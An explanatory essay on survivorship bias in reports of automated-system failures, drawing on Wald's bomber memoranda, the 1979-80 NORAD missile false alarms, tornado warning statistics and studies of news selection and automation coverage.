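# Survivorship bias in reports of automated-system failures

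## What is the bias, and is "survivorship bias" the right name for it?

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter, when the filter depends on the outcome under study. Investors commit it when they average the returns of funds that still exist and leave out those that closed. A related error affects beliefs about automated systems, meaning machines and software that give warnings or make decisions, because the public hears about them mostly when they fail.

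A bank's fraud filter compares each purchase with the customer's usual spending. When it correctly approves a grocery purchase, the bank keeps a line in a log that nobody will read. If it wrongly freezes the card of a traveller abroad, the traveller will complain, and the failure may appear in the news or in an incident database, a public collection of reported harms or failures that its compilers usually build from news stories. Anyone who later searches the news to find out how good the filter is will find the frozen card but not the approved purchase.

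That person lacks the denominator, which is the number of decisions, flights, miles or hours in which a failure could have happened. Dividing the number of failures by the denominator gives the failure rate. A news archive includes some of the failures but hardly ever the denominator. It also includes few near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

### Wald's bombers

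Most explanations of survivorship bias start with Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version of the story, officers bring him data on bullet holes in bombers that have returned from Germany. The fuselage has many holes and the engines have few, so the officers want to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there did not come back. The military takes his advice and loses fewer planes.

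Some of this is well supported. The mathematician Bill Casselman looked for evidence in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* and at first found only Wald's own memoranda and two vague remarks in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, Wald's colleague in the group. He later added a postscript conceding that his indignation had been "overblown", because Wallis had also published a short note in 1980 that confirms the central reasoning. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) quotes the same note. According to Wallis, the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and Wald saw that hits on vulnerable parts would be scarce on those planes because such hits were deadly. This is one man's recollection after nearly four decades, but he witnessed the events himself.

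Around 1943, Wald wrote eight memoranda on how to estimate the chance that a hit brings a plane down. The Center for Naval Analyses published them long after his death as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. The analyst in these memoranda knows how many planes went out, how many came back, and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but knows only the number of lost planes.

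Wald's shorter argument imagines the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane comes home and somebody can count its hits. Suppose that a plane survives each real hit with probability q, however many it has already taken. Then of the planes that dummy bullets would have hit twice, a fraction q² would have survived real ones. Working backwards, the share of planes that returned with two hits, divided by q², gives the share that dummy bullets would have hit twice, including those that in fact went down. The same division works for one hit, three hits and so on. If only enemy fire brings planes down, the results must add up to the share of planes that took any hit at all, which is everyone except the planes that returned untouched. Writing a₀, a₁, a₂ for the shares of all planes that returned with no hits, one hit and two hits:

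a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

In Wald's first example 400 planes go out and 380 return, 320 of them untouched, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, and 8 with three to five. The equation gives q ≈ 0.85, so about one hit in seven is fatal. (In later memoranda Wald relaxes the assumption that earlier damage makes no difference, and gets upper and lower limits instead of a single figure.) The result describes planes that nobody could examine, but the equation can't be solved without knowing how many planes set out.

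In the fifth memorandum, Wald considers the question in the legend, which is which parts of a plane are vulnerable. In his data, again hypothetical, 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits in total. He assumes that a bullet's chance of striking a given part equals that part's share of the plane's area. The chance of surviving a hit on that part is then the overall survival chance, 0.85, times the ratio of the part's share of the observed hits to its share of the area.

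| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The engines in this example have 39 holes, but would have about 54 if a hit were equally dangerous everywhere. The signal is this shortfall, which is much less striking than a blank patch on a diagram.

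Wald also made clear that the holes in returning planes cannot by themselves distinguish an area that is never hit from one where every hit is fatal. In both cases, the returning planes have no holes there. The analyst needs outside information about where bullets land, which Wald suggested getting from the known spread of the guns or from test firing with dummy bullets. The same problem arises below with news stories in place of bullet holes.

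The ending is the weakest part of the legend, because there seems to be no evidence that anyone moved armour because of Wald's results. Casselman writes that Wald gave no advice on what the military should do. That is slightly too strong, since Wald wrote in the closing comments of his last memorandum that such results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". But the aviation writer Bill Sweetman (2024), in *Everything you've been told about the 'Chickenpox bomber' is wrong, here's why…*, points out that by the time Wald had finished, the final wartime versions of the B-17 and B-24 bombers were already flying, with essentially the protection they kept until the end of the war. He adds that nobody who repeats the story can name a production batch in which the armour changed. According to the publisher's note to Wald, analysts later used his method on data from the Korean and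 Vietnam wars, but this doesn't show that any planes were refitted.

Sweetman's second objection is that fighter pilots knew which parts of a bomber mattered and aimed at the engines and cockpit. If so, hits were not spread evenly by area, and Wald's numbers would change. The officers' plan would still be wrong, because if the engines were hit more than their area predicts and returning planes still had few holes there, the engines were even more vulnerable than Wald's calculation implies.

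The picture of a plane covered in red dots is not from Wald's work. The designer Cameron Moll explains in *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes* that he drew "fictitious red dots" on the outline of an unsuitable aircraft around 2005 for conference talks. A Wikipedia contributor redrew it in 2016 on a Lockheed Ventura, which according to Sweetman spent most of its career hunting submarines and attacking ships. Liu notes that some of the dots are worse than arbitrary, because they fill the wing between the inner engines, which a 1943 German training poster marked as the most sensitive part of the B-24.

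### Missing failures and missing successes

The cases missing from reports of automated-system failures are mostly successes, whereas the cases missing from Wald's data were failures, the planes that went down. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) reverses Wald's example in the same way by applying it to unrecorded safe flights.

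The name still fits loosely if a "survivor" is whatever came through the filter, since a wrongly frozen card can become a story in a way that ten years of correct approvals cannot. But most readers will take a survivor to be a success and expect the bias to make the group look better, as it does with investment funds, when here it makes the group look worse. The name also fits poorly because Wald's filter excluded every downed plane, whereas editors and complaints departments let a few successes through and turn many failures away.

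"Survivorship bias" is worth keeping because people recognise the name, but "outcome-dependent reporting" is more exact. It means that an event's chance of being recorded depends on how the event turned out. The term covers Wald's planes as the extreme case, allows for weaker ones, and leaves open whether the record is too negative or too positive.

### How much the filter can distort

The size of the effect follows from three numbers. Let p be the failure rate, r_f the chance that a failure gets reported, and r_s the chance that a success does. Out of N decisions there will be about N·p failures, which produce N·p·r_f stories, and N·(1−p) successes, which produce N·(1−p)·r_s stories. N cancels, and the share of stories that are about failures is:

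p·r_f / (p·r_f + (1−p)·r_s)

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. Half of its failures make the news, and so does 1 success in 100,000. These figures are invented.

- There are 100 failures, which give 50 stories.
- There are 999,900 successes, which give about 10 stories.

So 50 of the 60 stories, or 83%, are about failures, even though the system works 99.99% of the time. Every story may be accurate. A reader goes wrong only by treating the stories as a representative sample of the system's decisions.

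Nor does the trouble lie in the low value of r_s by itself. If reporters covered failures and successes at the same rate, however low, the share of failure stories would equal p. The ratio between the two rates does the damage, and this is easier to see with odds:

odds that a story is about a failure = p/(1−p) × r_f/r_s

In the example, a failure is 50,000 times as likely as a success to be reported. This raises the odds of failure from roughly 1 to 10,000 among all cases to 5 to 1 among reported cases.

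A reader can infer how often a system fails from the stories about it only with a good estimate of r_f/r_s. If the system became ten times worse, with 1 decision in 1,000 wrong, the share of failure stories would rise from 83% to 98%. The share would rise just as much if the system stayed the same but the press reported successes a tenth as often. As in Wald's problem, a reader can't tell which of the two explanations is right from the mix of stories alone. An outside count of decisions and failures would settle it, much as knowing where bullets land did for Wald.

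Fifty of the hundred failures in the example never became stories, so the archive understates the number of failures even though it overstates how common they are relative to successes. Someone who corrects only for the overstatement will be too trusting. If r_f were 1 in 100, fifty failure stories would mean that 5,000 failures had occurred.

For simplicity, the formula counts each reported event once, but newspapers can cover a single spectacular failure for weeks. The proportion of articles about failures could well be higher than the proportion of events the formula gives.

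### Four outcomes when a person is in charge

Many automated systems work under human supervision, meaning that a person can check, stop or reverse their decisions. A person overrides the system when they reject what it decided or advised, whether rightly or wrongly. The labels "success" and "failure" are too coarse for these systems, because a good result can come from the system working correctly or from a person catching its mistake. There are four cases, and they differ greatly in how likely they are to leave a record.

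| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Routine success. Little or no record outside the system's own log. | Mistaken override. A record if visible harm follows, otherwise usually none. |
| **Machine wrong** | Failure. The likeliest case to leave a record, above all if someone gets hurt. | Rescue. Often no record, unless the person reports it or the danger was dramatic. |

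Mistaken overrides are perhaps the hardest to detect. A loan officer who turns down an applicant whom the software had correctly approved will never see that applicant repay the loan, so the decision still looks prudent. In a rescue, the person may know exactly what she prevented, but few organisations ask for a report when nothing goes wrong.

Among override cases, rescues are evidence for the value of supervision, and mistaken overrides are evidence against it. A record that consists mainly of accepted machine errors leaves out most of both.

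In a warning system, "machine wrong" covers both false alarms, where the system warns of a threat that doesn't exist, and misses, where it fails to warn of a real one. The two error rates need separate denominators, because a false alarm can happen only when there is no threat and a miss only when there is one. Where real threats are rare, years of operation may reveal a lot about a system's false alarms but almost nothing about its misses.

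People also tend to err in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, which lets machine errors through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the human alternative. This leads people to override it when they shouldn't. Someone who knows a system mainly through its reported failures, which also come to mind most easily, seems more at risk of algorithm aversion.

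## How do a warning system's famous failures compare with its full log?

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives a count of both the American missile warning system's famous alarms and the far more numerous ones that never became famous. The count covers 1979 and the first half of 1980. The senators were investigating two false alarms in June 1980 that had sent bomber crews to their aircraft.

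### Three levels of conference

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, collected the warning data. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's backup in Maryland.

Satellites detected the heat of a burning missile motor, while ground radars tracked the missile itself. Because these are different physical signals, staff could use one to check the other. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground.

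When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, officers at the command posts conferred. They had three kinds of conference:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers at the four posts. They also held one routinely when a change to the sensors might produce odd readings.
- A threat assessment conference followed if a threat seemed possible. It brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off first steps to protect American forces.
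- A missile attack conference would bring in the President.

Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers thus held 3,850 display conferences, or about seven a day, and 96% of them were routine. They held one threat assessment conference for roughly every 960 display conferences, or one for every 37 that concerned a possible threat. They held no missile attack conferences in these years or before.

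Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980, and the senators don't explain why.

### November 1979: the simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, although neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense was aboard.

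The crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos also went on alert, according to Phillips in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 Harvard Crimson article. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. The sensors had detected no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start.

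In the popular version, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Government officials also had trouble getting a clear account. David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called the Pentagon's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" in a handwritten note recorded in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

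Even the most quoted detail is hard to date. In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a 3 a.m. call saying that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates them to the following June. The June date is at least consistent with the hour, since the first alarm that month began before 2:30 a.m. in Washington.

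### June 1980: the faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip costing 46 cents apparently began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. (An outside contractor concluded that the chip was to blame, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.)

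In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig (2023) reconstructs the sequence of events from declassified papers and the Senate report. These sources disagree in places, but the outline is clear.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the SAC display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers and had them start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed in the aircraft. Within minutes, the SAC display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's display, which had shown no threat, showed 200 missiles from submarines.

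The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a missile display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. Hart and Goldwater write that staff at every command post were already convinced that the data were wrong, and that the officer escalated to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous", and it seems odd to end a false alarm by taking it to a higher level. The escalation triggered the standard protective steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already judged the data false, and stayed up for several hours. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post taxied into position but didn't take off.

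Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that staff had recognised the data as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens matched no pattern that a real attack would produce, and because the fault was random, different command posts saw different numbers. A fault that sent the same plausible numbers to everyone would have been harder to spot, although the sensors would still have contradicted it.

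Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false data reappeared. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon's display conference lasted about two minutes, but SAC didn't end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading. Podvig finds the delay hard to justify, since everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

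Of the four outcomes above, the June alarms were largely rescues, because the machine was wrong and people rejected its warnings. Hart and Goldwater concluded for this reason that the system as a whole had "worked properly", and that the country had not come close to nuclear war. They also defended the order to start engines as a prudent step to help the aircraft survive a possible attack, and noted that it did not automatically lead to sending the aircraft on nuclear missions. Still, SAC staff acted on the false display even though NORAD had told them it had no sign of a launch. After June, SAC's duty officer had instructions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings under most conditions before alerting the crews.

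### The two threat conferences that few people remember

The other two threat assessment conferences are much less well known. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the conference call at four in the morning. In a memorandum that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon duty officer considered starting a call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

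Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the event, however, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling space object look less likely. The investigators may have learned more in the following year, but the single line in the Senate report doesn't mention the earlier doubt.

The alarm of 15 March 1980 was different because the missiles were real. Soviet forces launched them from near the Kuril Islands for training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once staff had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then, SAC had changed its readiness and the National Emergency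 Airborne Command Post had begun to roll, much as it would in June.

The forgotten October and March alarms do not appear to have been trivial. Odom found the first "very chilling", and on paper the response to the second was not very different from that of 3 June. But the November alarm leaked to the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* within days, and the *Post* had the June story by 6 June. Writing in 1981, Phillips could find no public information on what the military had done in October or March. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) appeared more than forty years after the call it describes. So there was selection even among the four most serious alarms, and the two that became famous were those in which equipment or software had created false signs of an attack from nothing.

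### The errors that nobody logged

The log lacks records of the type of error that caused the famous failures. All 3,703 routine conferences followed either a physical signal that a sensor had detected or a change to the sensors. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of false data that originated inside a computer or communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought that such errors happened two or three times a year.

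Over eighteen months, that would be between three and five errors. This is negligible next to 3,703 routine conferences, but it is about as many as all the threat assessment conferences. Because the figure was estimated from memory, without records, the true number could be much higher, particularly if staff forgot errors that vanished quickly.

One such error occurred on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and the backup centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. No one convened a conference. NORAD began to look into it, but the public didn't learn of it until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. The documents describe it as a smaller version of the 3 June alarm. Without that alarm, it would probably have remained one of the two or three errors a year that staff vaguely recalled.

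The record exists largely because of publicity. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for the investigation on 20 June 1980, two weeks after the first newspaper story. The investigation produced both the admission about unlogged errors and the published count of routine conferences, against which the failures can be compared. Publicity may also have helped NORAD get funding. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and was refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

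### Four threat conferences or five?

Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, but Phillips lists five, and so does the GAO. The extra one is 6 June 1980.

Documents from the time support the senators. A White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, states that staff had contained the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, likewise has only a missile display conference on 6 June. The most likely explanation is that later writers assumed that two alarms with the same cause had gone equally far. (Phillips also gives 148 conferences about possible threats, where the senators' figures add up to 147.)

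A more important difficulty is deciding what counts as a false alarm, because the failure rate depends on it. Phillips calls all five events "false alerts", although real missiles caused the one in March. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or about one every two and a half years. Twenty months later, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Both men could be right if they were using different definitions. Counting every display conference about a possible threat that turned out to be nothing gives about two false alarms a week.

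### What the log cannot show

The 3,703 routine conferences shouldn't be counted as 3,703 successes, so they don't show that the system was right more than 99.9% of the time. In many of them, a satellite had picked up heat that resembled a missile launch, and people had to work out that it wasn't a threat. These cases could be described either as false alarms that people corrected or as the machine passing on doubtful signals, as it was designed to do. The counts don't separate them from conferences about changes to the sensors, where there may have been nothing to correct.

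Display conferences are also an incomplete denominator, because they leave out the hours in which the sensors detected nothing and nobody needed to confer. A false alarm rate per hour of operation would be far lower than a rate per conference, and neither is correct for every purpose.

The log is even less informative about misses. No country attacked the United States with missiles in these eighteen months, so the system had no opportunity to miss an attack. Comparing a full list of Soviet test launches with what the sensors picked up could have provided a partial check, but Hart and Goldwater give no such comparison. The senators wondered whether staff who were so good at dismissing bad data could have dealt with a real attack that came mixed with bad data, but the log doesn't show that either.

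Calm conditions may also have helped these alarms end safely. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that the same false alarms might have been more dangerous during a serious crisis with Moscow, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. Four alarms that ended safely are weak evidence about how the next one would end. Counting more routine conferences would add little, since they didn't involve the same judgement under the same pressure.

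### Tornado warnings and the "cry wolf" effect

Tornadoes are common enough in the United States for forecasters to measure both false alarms and missed tornadoes. The National Weather Service compares each tornado warning with reports from the area and period it covered. In recent years, roughly 70% of warnings have been false alarms, and between a third and two-fifths of tornadoes have occurred without a warning. The 70% is a share of warnings, not of days, and the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day is tiny. Both figures also depend on someone finding evidence of the tornado, so a correct warning for empty countryside can be counted as a false alarm.

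False alarms waste people's time, and they do further harm if they teach people to ignore later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found evidence of this effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

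Survey results are less consistent. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states and found no such relationship. The casualty data don't rely on what people say they did, but counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for. Some cry wolf effect seems likely, though its size is quite uncertain.

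Lim and colleagues also found that residents believed tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and that their estimates were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms in their county. A tornado that destroys a town after a warning is news for days, while a warning that comes to nothing is easily forgotten. With missile warnings, by contrast, the public has heard of little besides false alarms, because there has never been an attack to report.

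## Why do failures become news when routine successes do not?

In early 1980, American officers held about twelve routine missile display conferences a day. Even an editor who knew about all of them would have had nothing to print, because each was much like the last and nothing came of it. The alarm of 3 June, by contrast, was a distinct event with a strange cause and a possible consequence that any reader could understand.

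The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge gave the classic account of how editors choose news in *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They listed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, and proposed that an event with few or none of them would not become news. They tested the theory on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and most of the data fitted it.

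One factor in whether an event becomes news is "frequency", or how long the event takes to unfold. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, explain that an event on roughly the same timescale as the news medium, such as a murder, is more likely to become news than a social trend. A single correct automated decision, such as an approved purchase, is over in a second but matters to hardly anyone. Ten million approved purchases matter a great deal, but they form a trend that newspapers don't have to report on any particular day.

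In *What is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) returned to the question for the digital age and expanded their list to fifteen news values. *News Values*, an online course page, defines several of them, including surprise, relevance to the audience, the involvement of powerful people, and magnitude, which means that an event may affect many people or affect a few severely. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian has surprise and magnitude, while a car stopping for one has neither. A success can also be news if it is surprising, as a city's first driverless taxi is, although the taxi's thousandth trip is not. This account therefore doesn't require editors to dislike machines or prefer bad news.

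Lists like these are easier to apply to published stories than to use for predicting which events will become news. Almost any published story has at least one of fifteen elements. A researcher who starts from published stories also never sees the events that editors passed over, just as Wald couldn't examine the planes that didn't return.

### Do readers prefer bad news?

Editors also have to consider what people will read. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) concluded that negative wording increased readership. They analysed 22,743 randomised trials from Upworthy, a website that tested different versions of its stories on its readers. The trials covered about 105,000 versions and generated some 5.7 million clicks. Random assignment allowed the researchers to separate the effect of negative words from the effect of a story's subject,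 which they couldn't have done by simply comparing popular and unpopular articles.

People may also share bad news more readily. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding in its title, and such sharing would give journalists another reason to write negative stories. The older evidence is more mixed. According to the review in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, people generally use more positive language than negative, and positive feeling is more common than negative on Twitter. But the review also cites work showing that people remember bad events better and that bad events have more influence on the impressions people form.

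A taste for negative headlines probably explains part of why failures become news, but it can't explain all of it. The Upworthy trials compared ways of presenting stories that the site had already chosen to run. A bank's correct approval of a grocery purchase would not be news however it was worded.

### A test with a nearly complete list: causes of death

A better test of selection starts with a list of events and checks which ones reached the news. Deaths in the United States suit this test because the authorities assign a main cause to every registered death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths in 2023 with that year's coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It includes the twelve leading causes of death, plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. Together, these causes accounted for 76%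 of all deaths.

The researchers compared each cause's share of these deaths with its share of the articles about any of the fifteen causes. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) describes how they counted the articles. An article generally had to use relevant words more than once, which removed most passing mentions, such as those in obituaries. Articles about prevention or treatment were also included, so a story on insulin prices counted as coverage of diabetes.

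These are the results for the *New York Times*:

| Cause | Share of deaths | Coverage relative to share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | About a tenth |
| Cancer | 27% | Between a sixth and a seventh |
| Homicide | Under 1% | 43 times |
| Terrorism | Under 0.001% (16 deaths) | Over 18,000 times |

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage across the three outlets, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of it. Despite their different politics, the outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics. When Acisu ran the same searches on more than 200 American news sources, cancer and COVID-19 got somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall pattern was similar.

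Dividing the homicide figure by the heart disease figure shows that homicide got roughly 450 times as much coverage per death. This ratio is a counterpart to r_f/r_s in the formula above, except that both events are deaths. Harm alone is evidently not enough to make news. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data points out that tomorrow's headline about them would be the same as today's. If a death can be too ordinary to report, a machine's correct decision is much less likely to be reported, so r_f/r_s for automated systems is presumably far larger than 450.

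The exact multiples are less reliable than the overall pattern. The terrorism figure divides articles about terrorism anywhere, including in foreign conflicts, by deaths in the United States alone, and 2023 was the year of the Hamas attack on Israel. The homicide search included words such as "assault", "shooting" and "killing", so it would also have caught articles about violence not counted in American homicide statistics. Both choices make the imbalance look larger. But heart disease and cancer would still be badly under-covered even if the count of homicide articles were several times too high.

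Our World in Data's complaint is that readers draw false conclusions from news coverage. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime had fallen a lot over the period. Our World in Data doesn't argue that coverage should match deaths. A newspaper that wrote constantly about kidney failure would be dull and soon go out of business, and the site acknowledges that its own articles don't match the scale of the world's problems either.

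### Thirty years of "glitches"

The largest historical count for software is *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* by Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014). They searched three news archives for English-language articles published between January 1980 and July 2012 that contained the word "glitch". They had also tried "bug", "error", "malfunction" and other words, but these mostly returned articles about insects, sports and mechanical breakdowns.

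The search produced 386,381 articles. Many covered the same event, so the researchers wrote a program that linked articles with similar wording if they appeared within a week of each other, which left 58,577 stories. They then read articles from 6,705 of these stories and found that only 59% concerned software, so the number of software stories is closer to 35,000.

Most of the problems were minor. About 40% of the software stories that Ko and colleagues read involved a delay, usually of hours or days, and 12.5% involved a permanent loss of money, goods or data. Only 1.2% reported a death, 1.0% an injury, and 0.7% a loss of access to food or shelter. From these shares, they estimated that the news reported a software problem with at least one of these severe consequences about once a month.

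That estimate is rough. The separate projections for the three kinds of harm add up to about 1,000 stories, which would be two or three a month unless many stories involved more than one kind. The projections assume that small stories were as likely to involve severe harm as large ones, although the sample included every story with six or more articles. If deaths attract more coverage, the true number would be lower. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because "glitch" is a mild word that reporters may avoid when many people have died.

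Severity had little effect on which stories got the most coverage. Of the 100 most covered, 66 were about delays to voting, flights, trading or launches. Only one, about the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars, involved deaths. Voting machines, space missions and stock exchanges came up repeatedly. Their failures happened on a known day with reporters already present, so they suited the news better than a more harmful fault in a hospital's records might have.

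Ko and colleagues wanted to measure how many people each problem affected, but articles rarely say how frequent or widespread a problem is, so the researchers had to record the kind of harm instead. They didn't calculate how often this information is missing, but they had read a great many articles. A reader therefore usually can't find the denominator in the story itself.

We can't use the count to work out what share of software news is about failure, since it includes only articles containing a word for failure. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. In North America, the number of stories fell from several hundred a month around 2000 to about 100 by the end of the period. Ko and colleagues suggest that software may have improved, that journalists may have stopped finding its faults surprising, or that newspapers had less money and companies became better at hiding problems.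 In the terms used earlier, either p or r_f may have fallen, and we can't tell which from the archive.

### Is coverage of automation mostly about failure?

If failures had such an advantage everywhere, one would expect news about automation to be gloomy. It is not.

In *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, Brantner and Saurwein (2021) examined Austrian news from 1991 to 2018. They took a random sample of articles that mentioned robots, algorithms, artificial intelligence or automation, and coded the 1,176 that were about these subjects. About 44% were positive or fairly positive, 17% were negative or fairly negative, and most of the rest took no position. About 39% mentioned a risk. The most common risk, a shortcoming of the technology, appeared in 162 articles (about 14%). Others included job losses and ethical worries, which can arise even when a machine works as intended.

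Coverage varied considerably by subject. Articles on robotics were the most favourable, and 32% of them mentioned a risk, compared with 61% of articles on algorithms, which were almost exactly balanced in tone on average. Risks also became more prominent over time, and from 2015 about half of all articles mentioned one. Brantner and Saurwein review earlier research with similar results, including an analysis of the *New York Times* that found more optimism than pessimism about AI over thirty years. Robotic surgery is one exception, as most articles about it in American newspapers between 2010 and 2015 had a negative slant.

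Coverage of self-driving cars also leans towards the positive. Between May 2017 and October 2018, five leading German newspapers and news sites ran 359 articles on autonomous driving. Roughly three-quarters were neutral in tone, while 59% mentioned an opportunity and 35% a risk. In the two weeks after an accident, the tone became more negative, particularly in headlines, but the balance of arguments in the articles hardly changed. Over the whole period, headlines that took a side were more often negative than positive, while the reverse was true of articles.

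The most recent of these analyses, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's research service, is *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026). It covers 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025, collected from popular online media in the 27 EU countries. Software classified 47.3% of the articles as neutral, 38.2% as positive and 14.4% as negative.

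The busiest day was 11 October 2024, with 53 articles, more than ten times the daily average. Elon Musk had presented the Cybercab, a two-door Tesla intended as a driverless taxi, and no car had crashed. Other peaks came in June 2025, when Tesla launched its robotaxi service, and in October 2025, when the carmaker Stellantis announced a partnership with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn.

Damjanovski and colleagues also used software to group the articles by topic. The four largest groups, with 489 articles in total, covered launches, expansions and technical progress at Tesla, Waymo and other companies. The three groups about trouble had only about 120 in total, and one of those groups was about protests in Los Angeles in which people vandalised Waymo's cars, not about a failure of the machines.

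The evidence suggests that news about automation covers announcements, demonstrations and failures but not routine operation, so it is wrong to say that this news is mostly about failure. Unlike a year of uneventful taxi rides, a launch has a date, something new to report and often a famous person on stage.

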